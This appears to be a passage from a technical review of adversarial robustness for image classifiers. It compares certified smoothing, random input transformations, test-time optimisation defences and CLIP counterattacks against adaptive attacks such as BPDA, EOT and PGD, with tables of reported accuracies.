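On CIFAR-10, the deterministic network LipNeXt matches smoothing at small ℓ2 radii and has far better clean accuracy, but it does worse than smoothing at larger radii. At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of images, more than this smoothed classifier gets right without any attack. The smoothing figures come from 500 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

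On ImageNet, smoothing leads by more than 40 points. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 100 ImageNet images, which leaves a standard error of about five points, too small to explain the gap. Each smoothing certificate takes 10,100 runs of a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. LipNeXt's network is larger, with two billion parameters, but it runs only once.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports still higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 84.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5. At a radius of 1.0 it reports 40.5%, below the 46.6% that Hedayatnia and colleagues reached by smoothing.

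Under ℓ∞ budgets, the difference depends on the size of the perturbation. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converted ℓ2 certificates can match the best ℓ∞ results. The table roughly supports this at 2/255, but they probably can't match them at 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The smoothing accuracy of Hedayatnia and colleagues is 46.6% at a radius of 1.0 and falls by about eight points for every 0.25 of radius. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be near 23% at 1.74, compared with SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255.

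## Do fixed or random changes to the input stop an attacker who knows them?

Like randomised smoothing, many other defences change the picture before classifying it, but they offer no proof of robustness. They compress it, round its pixel values, shift it or distort it, and rely on the change to destroy a finely tuned perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. Some make the same change every time, and others choose a new one at random for each query. Many run quickly and fit in front of an existing network, which makes them attractive if they work.

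### Compression and rounding

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value in fewer bits. To keep i bits, it takes a value x between 0 and 1 and computes

q(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1)·x) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Rounding pixel values to 3 bits leaves eight levels, 1/7 (about 0.143) apart. JPEG compression instead cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones.

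Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested reducing images to 3 bits per value and compressing them as JPEGs at a quality of 75 out of 100. They also tested three random methods. The first crops the picture at random and enlarges the crop. The second deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The third, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

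Fixed or random changes to the input work well against an attacker who ignores them. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) reports that eleven attacks computed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 2.27% on average. Reducing the attacked images to 4 bits raised this to 44.82%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood raised it to 77.27%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.84% to 93.11% with 4 bits and to 89.29% with the median.

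An attacker who plans for the rounding loses much less. At 3 bits, a pixel value of 0.56 rounds to 4/7, and a budget of 8/255 (0.031) can't push it below the threshold at 0.5. A value of 0.52 also rounds to 4/7, but the attacker can push it below the threshold so that it rounds to 3/7, a change more than four times as large as the budget. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 22% of them would be close enough to a threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. Each would move by 0.143, so the average change would be 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as without rounding but concentrated in fewer pixels.

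Rounding removes the gradient, so the attacker uses BPDA, which here treats rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient. The network receives the rounded image, but each step updates the unrounded one.

Suppose that lowering a pixel value of 0.52 would raise the loss, and that each attack step lowers it by 2/255. The first two steps bring it to 0.512 and then 0.504, but the rounded value stays at 4/7. The third step brings it to 0.496, and the rounded value falls to 3/7. The attack succeeds because it accumulates these small changes in the unrounded image.

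Athalye and colleagues used the same stand-in against JPEG compression, and combined it with EOT for the methods that were both random and non-differentiable. The strongest of Guo's defences had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The new attacks reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, and made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer every time. *Shield* (2018), which describes a JPEG-based defence, says the defence is not a panacea and recommends combining it with others.

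### Random resizing and random pruning

Guo and colleagues believed their white-box attacks had failed because the attacker did not know the random draws. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relied on the same idea. Its defence resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random width and height r, between 299 and 330 pixels, and places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 × 331 pixels. Each size allows (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns in total.

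The defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 points on ImageNet pictures that the original networks had all classified correctly. Adversarial examples made without accounting for the random layers cut one network's accuracy to 0%, but the defended version classified 96.9% of them correctly. Xie and colleagues also combined the defence with an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once "computationally impossible".

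EOT uses only a sample of the possible sizes and positions. At each step, the attacker draws some new ones, for example 30, resizes and pads the current image in each of these ways, and averages the gradients. The chain rule gives each gradient with respect to the image before resizing and padding. The black border is constant, so it contributes nothing to this gradient. Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the derivative passes back through the same weights.

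Xie and colleagues tried attacking several patterns together, which left accuracy at 32.8%. But they used the same patterns throughout the attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images overfitted to them. EOT prevents this by drawing new patterns at every step. At a budget of 0.031, it reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

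Dhillon and colleagues' stochastic activation pruning randomises the network instead of the input image. At every layer, it sets randomly chosen outputs to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode.

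| Defence | Dataset | Original evaluation | Accuracy in the 2018 re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, strongest of five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues, resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | one-step attacks only | 0% |

### How plain PGD beats weak randomness

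These results seemed to show that an attacker must average over the random draws to beat a random defence. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by repeating published attacks without EOT, so that each step used the gradient from a single draw. They used more or smaller steps where necessary.

| Defence | Gradients per image, with EOT | Success | Gradients per image, without EOT | Success |
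|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-WTA | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues, detection of adversarial examples | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

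Plain PGD succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, and against four of the five defences it needed far fewer gradients. Gao and colleagues group all five as random, but k-WTA is deterministic, so averaging smooths over jumps in the network's output instead of random draws. Against resizing and padding, PGD succeeded with 200 gradients, so the attacker saw at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, less than 2%.

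Plain PGD can average over the random draws because its steps accumulate. Suppose the attacker should lower a certain pixel, but the randomness makes each gradient's sign correct only 60% of the time. In 200 steps of 0.2/255, about 120 go the right way and 80 go the wrong way. The pixel therefore moves a net distance of about 40 steps, or 8/255, in the right direction, with a typical deviation of 14 steps. It almost always moves the right way, even though each gradient is unreliable. With steps of 8/255, the same gradients would move the pixel back and forth across its range, and its final position would depend on the last few draws.

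Stronger randomness makes the attack take longer. If each gradient had the right sign only 51% of the time, the attacker would need more than 20,000 steps for the same reliability. Gao and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers, trying to force a chosen wrong answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, 1,000 steps of plain PGD succeeded 34.8% of the time. With the same number of gradients, 100 steps that each averaged ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time. Randomly rotating the picture by up to 90 degrees either way gave much weaker protection. Fifty steps of plain PGD fooled the classifier on every image, as did ten steps with five draws each.

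### Robustness bought with errors

A defender could respond by adding more randomness. Strong random changes make an ordinary network misclassify too many clean pictures, so the defender has to retrain it on randomly changed pictures. Retraining makes the network more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on which random change is applied. If the answer didn't depend on the change at all, the defended network would behave exactly like an undefended one. Gao and colleagues argue that such defences therefore lose robustness as they regain accuracy.

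They demonstrate this with a problem in which each input is a single number x. Inputs of class +1 follow a bell curve centred on 1, and inputs of class −1 follow one centred on −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier answers with the sign of x, and the attacker may shift x by up to ε. The defence adds random noise θ from a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation σ. It has three versions:

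- Before retraining, the answer is the sign of x + θ. The noise has moved both classes up by 1, so inputs of class −1 now centre on the boundary and the classifier gets half of them wrong.
- After retraining, the boundary has moved too, and the answer is the sign of x + θ − 1.
- With majority voting, the retrained classifier votes over many draws of θ. As the number of draws grows, the noise cancels and the answer approaches the sign of x, which is the undefended classifier.

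Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The undefended classifier is right on a share Φ(1) of clean inputs and Φ(1 − ε) of attacked ones. Adding the noise widens the bell curves to a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so after retraining the shares are

clean: Φ( 1 / √(1 + σ²) ),  attacked: Φ( (1 − ε) / √(1 + σ²) )

Before retraining, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the classifier is right on 92.1% of clean inputs from class +1 and 50% of those from class −1. Under attack, these accuracies fall to 85.6% and 36.2%. The table gives the average over both classes.

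| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack, share of all points | Right under attack, share of points first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Noise, before retraining | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Noise, after retraining | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Noise, with majority voting | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

By the measure in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use, the noise makes the classifier more robust, retraining removes about half the gain, and voting removes the rest. But robust accuracy is normally defined as a share of all points, and by that definition the noise never helps at this budget. Robust accuracy is lowest with noise and no retraining, and voting only brings it back to its level before the noise was added.

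The measures give different results because they count errors caused by the noise differently. Out of 1,000 points, the undefended classifier gets 841 right, and the attack then fools it on 150 of them. With noise and no retraining, it gets only 711 right, and the attack fools it on 102 of them. The attack therefore causes 48 fewer errors, but the noise alone causes 130 more. Many of the points that the noise causes the classifier to get wrong were close to the boundary, where the attack would have succeeded anyway. The last column leaves them out, so the remaining points look harder to attack.

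Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent robustness results from these errors. Two features of the example limit how far it generalises. The loss before retraining occurs partly because the noise averages 1, and noise centred on zero would not require the boundary to move. If ε is larger than 1, the noise can also raise accuracy as a share of all points, because the attacker can push most points across the boundary and the noise pushes some of them back.

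Experiments on real networks still support the argument. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations to images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also the attack's success rate to nearly 100%, which leaves almost no robustness by either measure.

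*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging the scores over all random draws gives a deterministic function, like the ideal smoothed classifier. A defender who votes over enough draws to get stable answers therefore comes close to running a fixed classifier with a well-defined gradient, which EOT estimates.

### The barrage of random transformations

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, which uses far more randomness than the 2018 defences. It draws on 25 transformations, each weak on its own. For every query, BaRT picks several at random and applies them in random order, with random settings. One saves the picture at a JPEG quality between 55 and 95. Others swirl it, cut 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarge what remains, or shift its colours. Raff and colleagues chose the ranges for these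 settings by checking, on ten training pictures, that they could still tell what each one showed.

There are n!/(n − k)! ordered ways to pick k transformations out of n, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Picking five out of ten gives 30,240 sequences, before counting the random settings. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT had up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. According to an NVIDIA summary, BaRT's accuracy was 57.1% by a lenient measure that counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones.

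Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with both BPDA and EOT, averaging over 40 draws per step. They then checked whether their gradients were misleading. The gradients neither vanished nor exploded, but consecutive ones became less aligned as transformations were added, with their average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, falling from 0.283 with no transformations to 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single perturbation could fool the network under so many different transformations.

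However, very noisy gradient estimates would produce the same pattern, because consecutive estimates would point in different directions even when a good perturbation exists. The estimates also retained some signal, since their similarity with ten transformations was eight times the average of about 0.002 expected between two unrelated directions in a picture with 150,528 values.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the gradients were indeed the problem. For BPDA, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Each of the network's output pixels can depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further than that, so the network can't imitate this transformation. The attack also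 chains several imitations together, and one bad imitation can ruin the whole gradient.

Many of BaRT's transformations have exact gradients, so an attacker doesn't need imitations of them. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, because the original code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette with 40 steps at a budget of 16/255. They also tested a version without the non-differentiable transformations.

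| Gradient used for the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity (derivative of 1) | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Attacks that used trained imitations of the transformations did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations when computing gradients. With exact gradients, the accuracy of full BaRT fell from 52% to 25%. Much of its apparent strength therefore came from gradient masking.

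Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They started from 33 differentiable transformations, tuned their strengths and frequencies with an automatic search, and averaged the class probabilities over several random draws. This defence had 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette under standard EOT with cross-entropy, but 6.34% under their improved attack.

The improved attack differs from standard EOT in three ways, all of which relate to noise in the gradient:

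- It averages the network's scores over the draws and then raises the highest wrong score relative to the right one. Standard EOT averages a separate cross-entropy loss for each draw, which gives noisier gradients.
- It halves the gradient that flows through some of the network's internal branches, so that the part flowing through its shortcut connections counts for more. Earlier research had found that this helps adversarial examples transfer between networks. A random defence resembles a collection of networks, one for each draw, so the same method helps here.
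- It keeps several running averages of past gradients, with different memory lengths, and moves along their mean. This also cancels noise between steps.

All of these changes help the attack. Adding only the running averages to standard EOT lowered accuracy to 23%, while adding only the other two changes lowered it to 51%. The attack also needs many steps, since its success rate was still rising after a thousand.

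AutoAttack was much less effective than standard EOT, leaving 85.46% accuracy even with ten draws per gradient. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. This makes sense for a fixed network, but a random one may misclassify an input on one draw and classify it correctly on the next. The accuracy measured with AutoAttack can therefore be far too high for a random defence.

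The improved attack was less decisive on CIFAR-10. The table compares the tuned defence with ordinary networks that Sitawarin and colleagues tested on the same datasets. The attack budget is 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0% | 95.10% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
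| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

Random transformations alone kept nearly 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with none for an undefended network. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% for BaRT on CIFAR-10 under a customised white-box attack, and treats this as evidence that BaRT is one of the few defences to withstand tailored attacks. But accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and on Imagenette a better attack removed most of the accuracy that remained under standard EOT. Even if 30% is the true robust accuracy, it is a poor result, because an adversarially trained network has about the same clean accuracy, is 15 points more accurate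 under attack, and needs only one forward pass.

Even with adversarial training added, the random transformations were 4 points behind plain adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues trained with 50 attack steps, five times the usual number, but an attack on this defence needs more than a thousand. The network therefore learned from weak adversarial examples, as k-WTA networks do.

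### Does randomness make a fixed transformation stronger?

Sharad and colleagues compared bit-depth reduction alone with randomised squeezing, which first adds a random number between −δ and δ to every pixel value. On ImageNet, against attacks that ignored the defence, 5-bit reduction alone gave an average accuracy of 30.56% on attacked images, and adding noise with δ = 0.1 raised this to 67.97%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the noise, since noise without rounding gave 67.82%. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.4% to 63%.

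They then attacked both versions with full knowledge of the defence, using 100 ImageNet pictures and trying to force a chosen wrong answer. The attack succeeded against both, but the random version took more steps and larger perturbations. Against fixed bit-depth reduction, the attack gave the chosen class a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. Against randomised squeezing, it needed about 45 steps to reach only 0.6 with δ = 0.1, and about 140 with δ = 0.2. High-confidence adversarial examples needed a normalised ℓ2 perturbation of less than 0.02 against the fixed version, more than 0.025 with δ = 0.1, and more than 0.035 with δ = 0.2.

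As with k-WTA, requiring extra attack steps does not make the defence robust. Requiring larger perturbations is better evidence of robustness, since at some perturbation budgets the attacker would fool the fixed version but not the random one. To succeed under most random draws, an adversarial example has to lie some distance past the decision boundary, which takes a larger change to the image. A smaller change could be enough for an attacker who can submit the same image several times and needs only one success.

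The size of the effect is also uncertain. The measurements date from 2018, and Sitawarin and colleagues later showed that testing a random defence with the standard EOT attack can badly overstate its strength, so a better attack might find smaller perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several random defences, concluded that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it.

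### Averaging over fixed views

One kind of input transformation does seem to improve robustness without randomness. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues run an adversarially trained network on several fixed views of each picture and average its scores. The views are the original picture, its mirror image, and copies of both shifted by up to four pixels. A perturbation must then work on all these views together, even though it appears in a different place in each.

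On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.11% to 55.49% with eight views. Adding only the mirror image gave 54.81%. Across seven defended networks, the average gain was 2.04 points, and the strongest network improved from 63.29% to 64.55%. Pérez and colleagues reported the best set of views for each network, so these figures may be slightly high, but every set they tried on the TRADES network helped.

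Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. Mirroring and shifting only move pixel values to new positions, so the exact gradient passes through them. The gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy more than Square Attack did, and accuracy fell to 0.01% when Pérez and colleagues raised the budget to 64/255. On a smaller network, doubling the attack steps from 50 to 100 left the gain at 2.7 points.

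The views help only if the network was trained on similar ones. The TRADES network was not trained on blurred copies, and adding one lowered its robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points. Shifted copies also did harm when Pérez and colleagues removed shifting from training.

Gao and colleagues found the reverse for random defences, which protect a network only while it handles their changes badly. Here, averaging over views slightly improved the TRADES network's clean accuracy, from 84.92% to 85.14%, so the gain in robustness cannot come from errors that remove vulnerable pictures from the count. Averaging probably helps because mistakes on different views partly cancel, as they do when several classifiers are combined. However, eight views take eight forward passes, and the gain was only two points, compared with 17 points from adding generated images to a vision transformer's training data.

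## Does extra optimisation at test time improve on a fixed network?

Averaging over fixed views applies the same computation to every picture. Other defences run an optimisation loop tailored to each picture before classifying it. Some optimise the picture and then pass it to an ordinary classifier, while others leave the picture unchanged and adjust the classifier's weights or activations.

The argument for both designs is that the defender acts after the attacker. An ordinary network uses the same weights for every picture, and the attacker can study them before choosing a perturbation. A defence that optimises at test time can respond to the picture the attacker has submitted. Similar methods already help networks cope with natural damage such as blur and noise.

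Optimising the input after the attacker has chosen it helps less than it seems to, because the attacker knows how the defence will respond. Let φ(x) be the image that the optimisation loop produces from x. If the loop uses no randomness, f(φ(x)) is a fixed function of x, and the attacker can run it in advance on as many images as they like. The loop improves robustness only if this combined function has fewer adversarial examples than f alone.

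### Optimising the picture

Hedge Defense, which Boxi Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, shows how the first design works. The defender would like to undo the attack by raising the score of the true class, but doesn't know which class that is. Hedge Defense therefore attacks all K classes at once, looking for the change δ that solves

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255} Σₖ CE(f(x + δ), k)

The defence starts from a random point and takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255, which requires 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image. Boxi Wu and colleagues had found that the loss surface is smoother around the true class. If the network's current answer is wrong, the gradients against that answer should therefore be stronger and dominate the sum, moving the network away from it. Most correct answers should stay the same.

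### Adjusting the activations

Chen and colleagues' closed-loop control (2021) is an example of the second design. It assumes that the activations of clean pictures lie close to a simple surface in each layer, and that an attack pushes activations further from these surfaces as they pass through the network. The defender finds the surfaces in advance from training pictures. At test time, the defence adds an offset to each layer's output, using gradient descent to choose offsets that bring the activations back towards the surfaces.

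Suppose a layer has two outputs that are always equal for clean pictures. An attacked picture produces (3, 1). The nearest point with equal outputs is (2, 2), so the loop moves the offset towards (−1, 1). The weights stay the same, but the offset slightly changes what the network computes for this picture.

An attacker can break the defence with a form of BPDA by running the loop, treating the resulting offsets as constants, and computing the gradient of the final forward pass alone. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the offsets towards zero, and differentiating through the loop was too difficult. This attack avoids differentiating through the loop, and it doesn't need to steer the offsets because the attacker needs only a wrong answer.

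### Nine defences attacked again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) used that attack and others on nine recent defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255. The "static model" is the same network without the optimisation loop, and the time is relative to that network's.

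| Defence | Optimises | Time | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, stable neural ODE | activations | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Qian and colleagues, manifold transformation | picture | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alfarra and colleagues, anti-adversary | picture | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang and colleagues, AID-purifier | picture | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
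| Boxi Wu and colleagues, Hedge Defense | picture | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, closed-loop control (2/255) | activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues, score-based purification | picture | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues, natural supervision | picture | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, self-supervised purification | picture | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

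Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% for closed-loop control when they rebuilt the defence and repeated its original, non-adaptive test. Chen and colleagues had claimed 50%.

Five of the defences start from an adversarially trained network. None improved it, and four made it less robust. The other four start from networks with little or no robustness and add some, but three end below 13%. Yoon and colleagues' defence, a forerunner of purification with diffusion models, gained the most, but its 33.7% is still far below what adversarial training gives at the normal running time.

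Three of the four losses are only one or two points, and several of the tests used 1,000 pictures, so the exact differences are uncertain. However, the static models' figures come from attacks that work reliably on such networks, while a better attack might lower the defended models' figures further. Mao and colleagues' defence compares each picture with others in the same batch, and the re-evaluation used batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Fixing the defence's random draws lowered its accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

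AID-purifier did seem to help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at 12/255. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training exceeds 40% there.

### Why the original tests were too easy

Many of the original tests attacked the defended model with adversarial examples made against the static model. This can be a useful check, but several teams spoiled it by using the default output of AutoAttack's software, which is the original picture whenever the static model already misclassifies it or the attack fails.

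Suppose a static model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and AutoAttack fools it on 30 of those. It returns 30 altered pictures and 70 untouched ones. An evaluator who passes all 100 to the defended model is therefore testing it on 60 unperturbed pictures that the static model classifies correctly. The evaluator should include the failed perturbations, because one that nearly fooled the static model may fool the defended one. AutoAttack also doesn't push successful examples further once they cross the decision boundary, so a small correction by the test-time optimisation can undo them.

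Croce and colleagues replaced these images with ones that raised the loss as much as possible, whether or not they fooled the static model. For two of the three defences below, they also attacked the whole defence, including its test-time optimisation loop.

| Defence | AutoAttack's default output | Pictures that maximise the loss | Attack on the whole defence | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
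| Stable neural ODE | 60.9% | 52.2% | not needed | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | 69.2% | 65.9% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Natural supervision | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

In the first column, all three defences look better than their static models. Correcting the transfer test reverses this for the neural ODE, but reversing it for the other two also requires an attack that accounts for the loop. For Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues made adversarial examples with the loop shortened from 20 steps to five, averaging over four random starts. They then tested these examples on the full 20 steps.

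Long loops also weaken the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the whole loop as the identity and so gives the attacker a gradient only at the final picture. Shi and colleagues' defence distorts a picture in two ways and alters it until the classifier gives similar outputs for both versions. It takes five steps at each of eleven budgets and keeps the best result, which requires 110 forward and backward passes. Croce and colleagues attacked this defence by averaging the gradients at the intermediate pictures, so that the attack pushed the whole sequence of pictures towards a wrong answer. The original 51.02% came from a one-step attack on the static model. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, one-step attacks had often been more effective than PGD, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

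The anti-adversary shows most clearly that optimisation at test time can interfere with an attack without making the classifier more robust. It changes the image in two steps to increase the classifier's confidence in its current prediction. If an attack has made the network classify a cat as a dog, the defence makes the network more confident that it is a dog. Apart from rare numerical errors, the prediction never changes, so every adversarial example for the static model also works on the defended one.

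The high confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss, which hinders PGD. It also hinders Square Attack, which relies on the model's scores. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, left both versions at 66.6% accuracy after 10,000 queries. Adversarial examples transferred from the static model left both at 63.7%, so even the table's 66.6% overstates their robustness.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

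The same question now arises for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's encoding with the encodings of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Several recent defences try to protect CLIP without adversarial training.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked pictures are oddly stable. When they added a little random noise, the encoding of an attacked picture moved less than that of a clean one. Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), uses this as an alarm:

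1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value, and measure how far the encoding moves as a share of its original length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the picture as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, run PGD to push the encoding as far as possible from where it was. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

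The counterattack takes two gradient steps against small perturbations and five against larger ones. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the image encoder, in addition to the passes used to measure the noise. The table gives averages over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD.

| Model | Attack budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1/255 | 61.51% | 2.70% |
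| CLIP with TTC, 2 steps | 1/255 | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| CLIP | 4/255 | 61.51% | 0.09% |
| CLIP with TTC, 5 steps | 4/255 | 55.99% | 20.63% |

Five steps reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%, a large loss that the averages do not show. More importantly, the attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat defences of this kind. They derive an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack by a single step, so that PGD can differentiate through it, but report no results for it. No independent adaptive attack on TTC appears to have been published.

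TTC does badly against stronger attacks, even when they aren't designed to counter it. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured 78.8% accuracy on the Caltech101 dataset under one PGD step at 1/255, and 26.3% under 100 steps at 4/255. *TTP* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 6.8% across its datasets under the stronger attack, and attributes this mainly to the alarm missing adversarial examples.

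Newer defences have much better published results, but according to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), they are usually tested against an attacker who targets CLIP alone and doesn't know about the defence. Kim and Um's method, which counterattacks several altered views of each image, kept 80.6% accuracy on Caltech101 at an attack budget of 4/255. In a later comparison in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), it kept 47.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget and 5.67% at 16/255.

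Even more strangely, the defence introduced in *ReACT-CLIP* becomes more accurate as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 100-step PGD is 74.30% at 1/255, 83.00% at 4/255, 83.67% at 8/255 and 84.51% at 16/255. An attacker allowed 16/255 can also use perturbations of 1/255, so the true robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed 74.30%. Large perturbations made against undefended CLIP are probably easier for the defence to recognise and undo, so an attacker who knew about the defence would avoid them.

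Xing and colleagues also added TTC to encoders that had already been adversarially trained. Accuracy at 1/255 rose by 2.52 and 2.05 points for two of these, and from 20.00% to 33.85% for the Robust CLIP method. Hedge Defense had shown gains of two to four points on robust networks in the same kind of test, but those gains disappeared when the attack included the defence's optimisation loop.

### Stochastic resonance

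A defence can also use extra computation without optimising anything. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the picture by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, including diagonally. The network computes a grid of features for each shifted copy. The method moves each grid back into line with the original picture, averages the grids, and passes the result to the remaining layers:

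features = (1/N) · Σᵢ shift_backᵢ( φ(shiftᵢ(x)) ), with N = (2d + 1)²

The method uses 9 copies for d = 1, 25 for d = 2 and 49 for d = 3. "Stochastic resonance" is a signal-processing term for using added noise to recover detail, but the method tries all the shifts instead of drawing them at random. It is therefore a static defence, close to the averaging over fixed views that Pérez and colleagues tested, except that it averages features instead of final scores.

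Averaging the features of 49 copies removes only part of the attack's disturbance, because the disturbances to different copies are partly correlated. Lao and colleagues measured an average correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4 in most of the deeper layers of a vision transformer. With disturbances of equal size and a correlation of 0.35, averaging leaves √((1 + 48 × 0.35)/49), or about 60%, of the original disturbance, compared with a seventh if the disturbances were uncorrelated.

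The defence moderately improves the robustness of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 46.37% to 55.17%, or to 52.39% when the attacker used the gradients of every shifted copy. When an image counted as correct only if all of several attacks failed, the static model's accuracy was 45.90% and the defended model's was 50.95% against an attacker with full knowledge. Clean accuracy barely changed.

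This gain of about five points is better supported than TTC's, because the attack includes the whole defence. But Lao and colleagues ran the attack themselves and report no AutoAttack result for the adaptive setting. On the static model, AutoAttack was nearly two points stronger than their combined attacks, so the real gain may be smaller.

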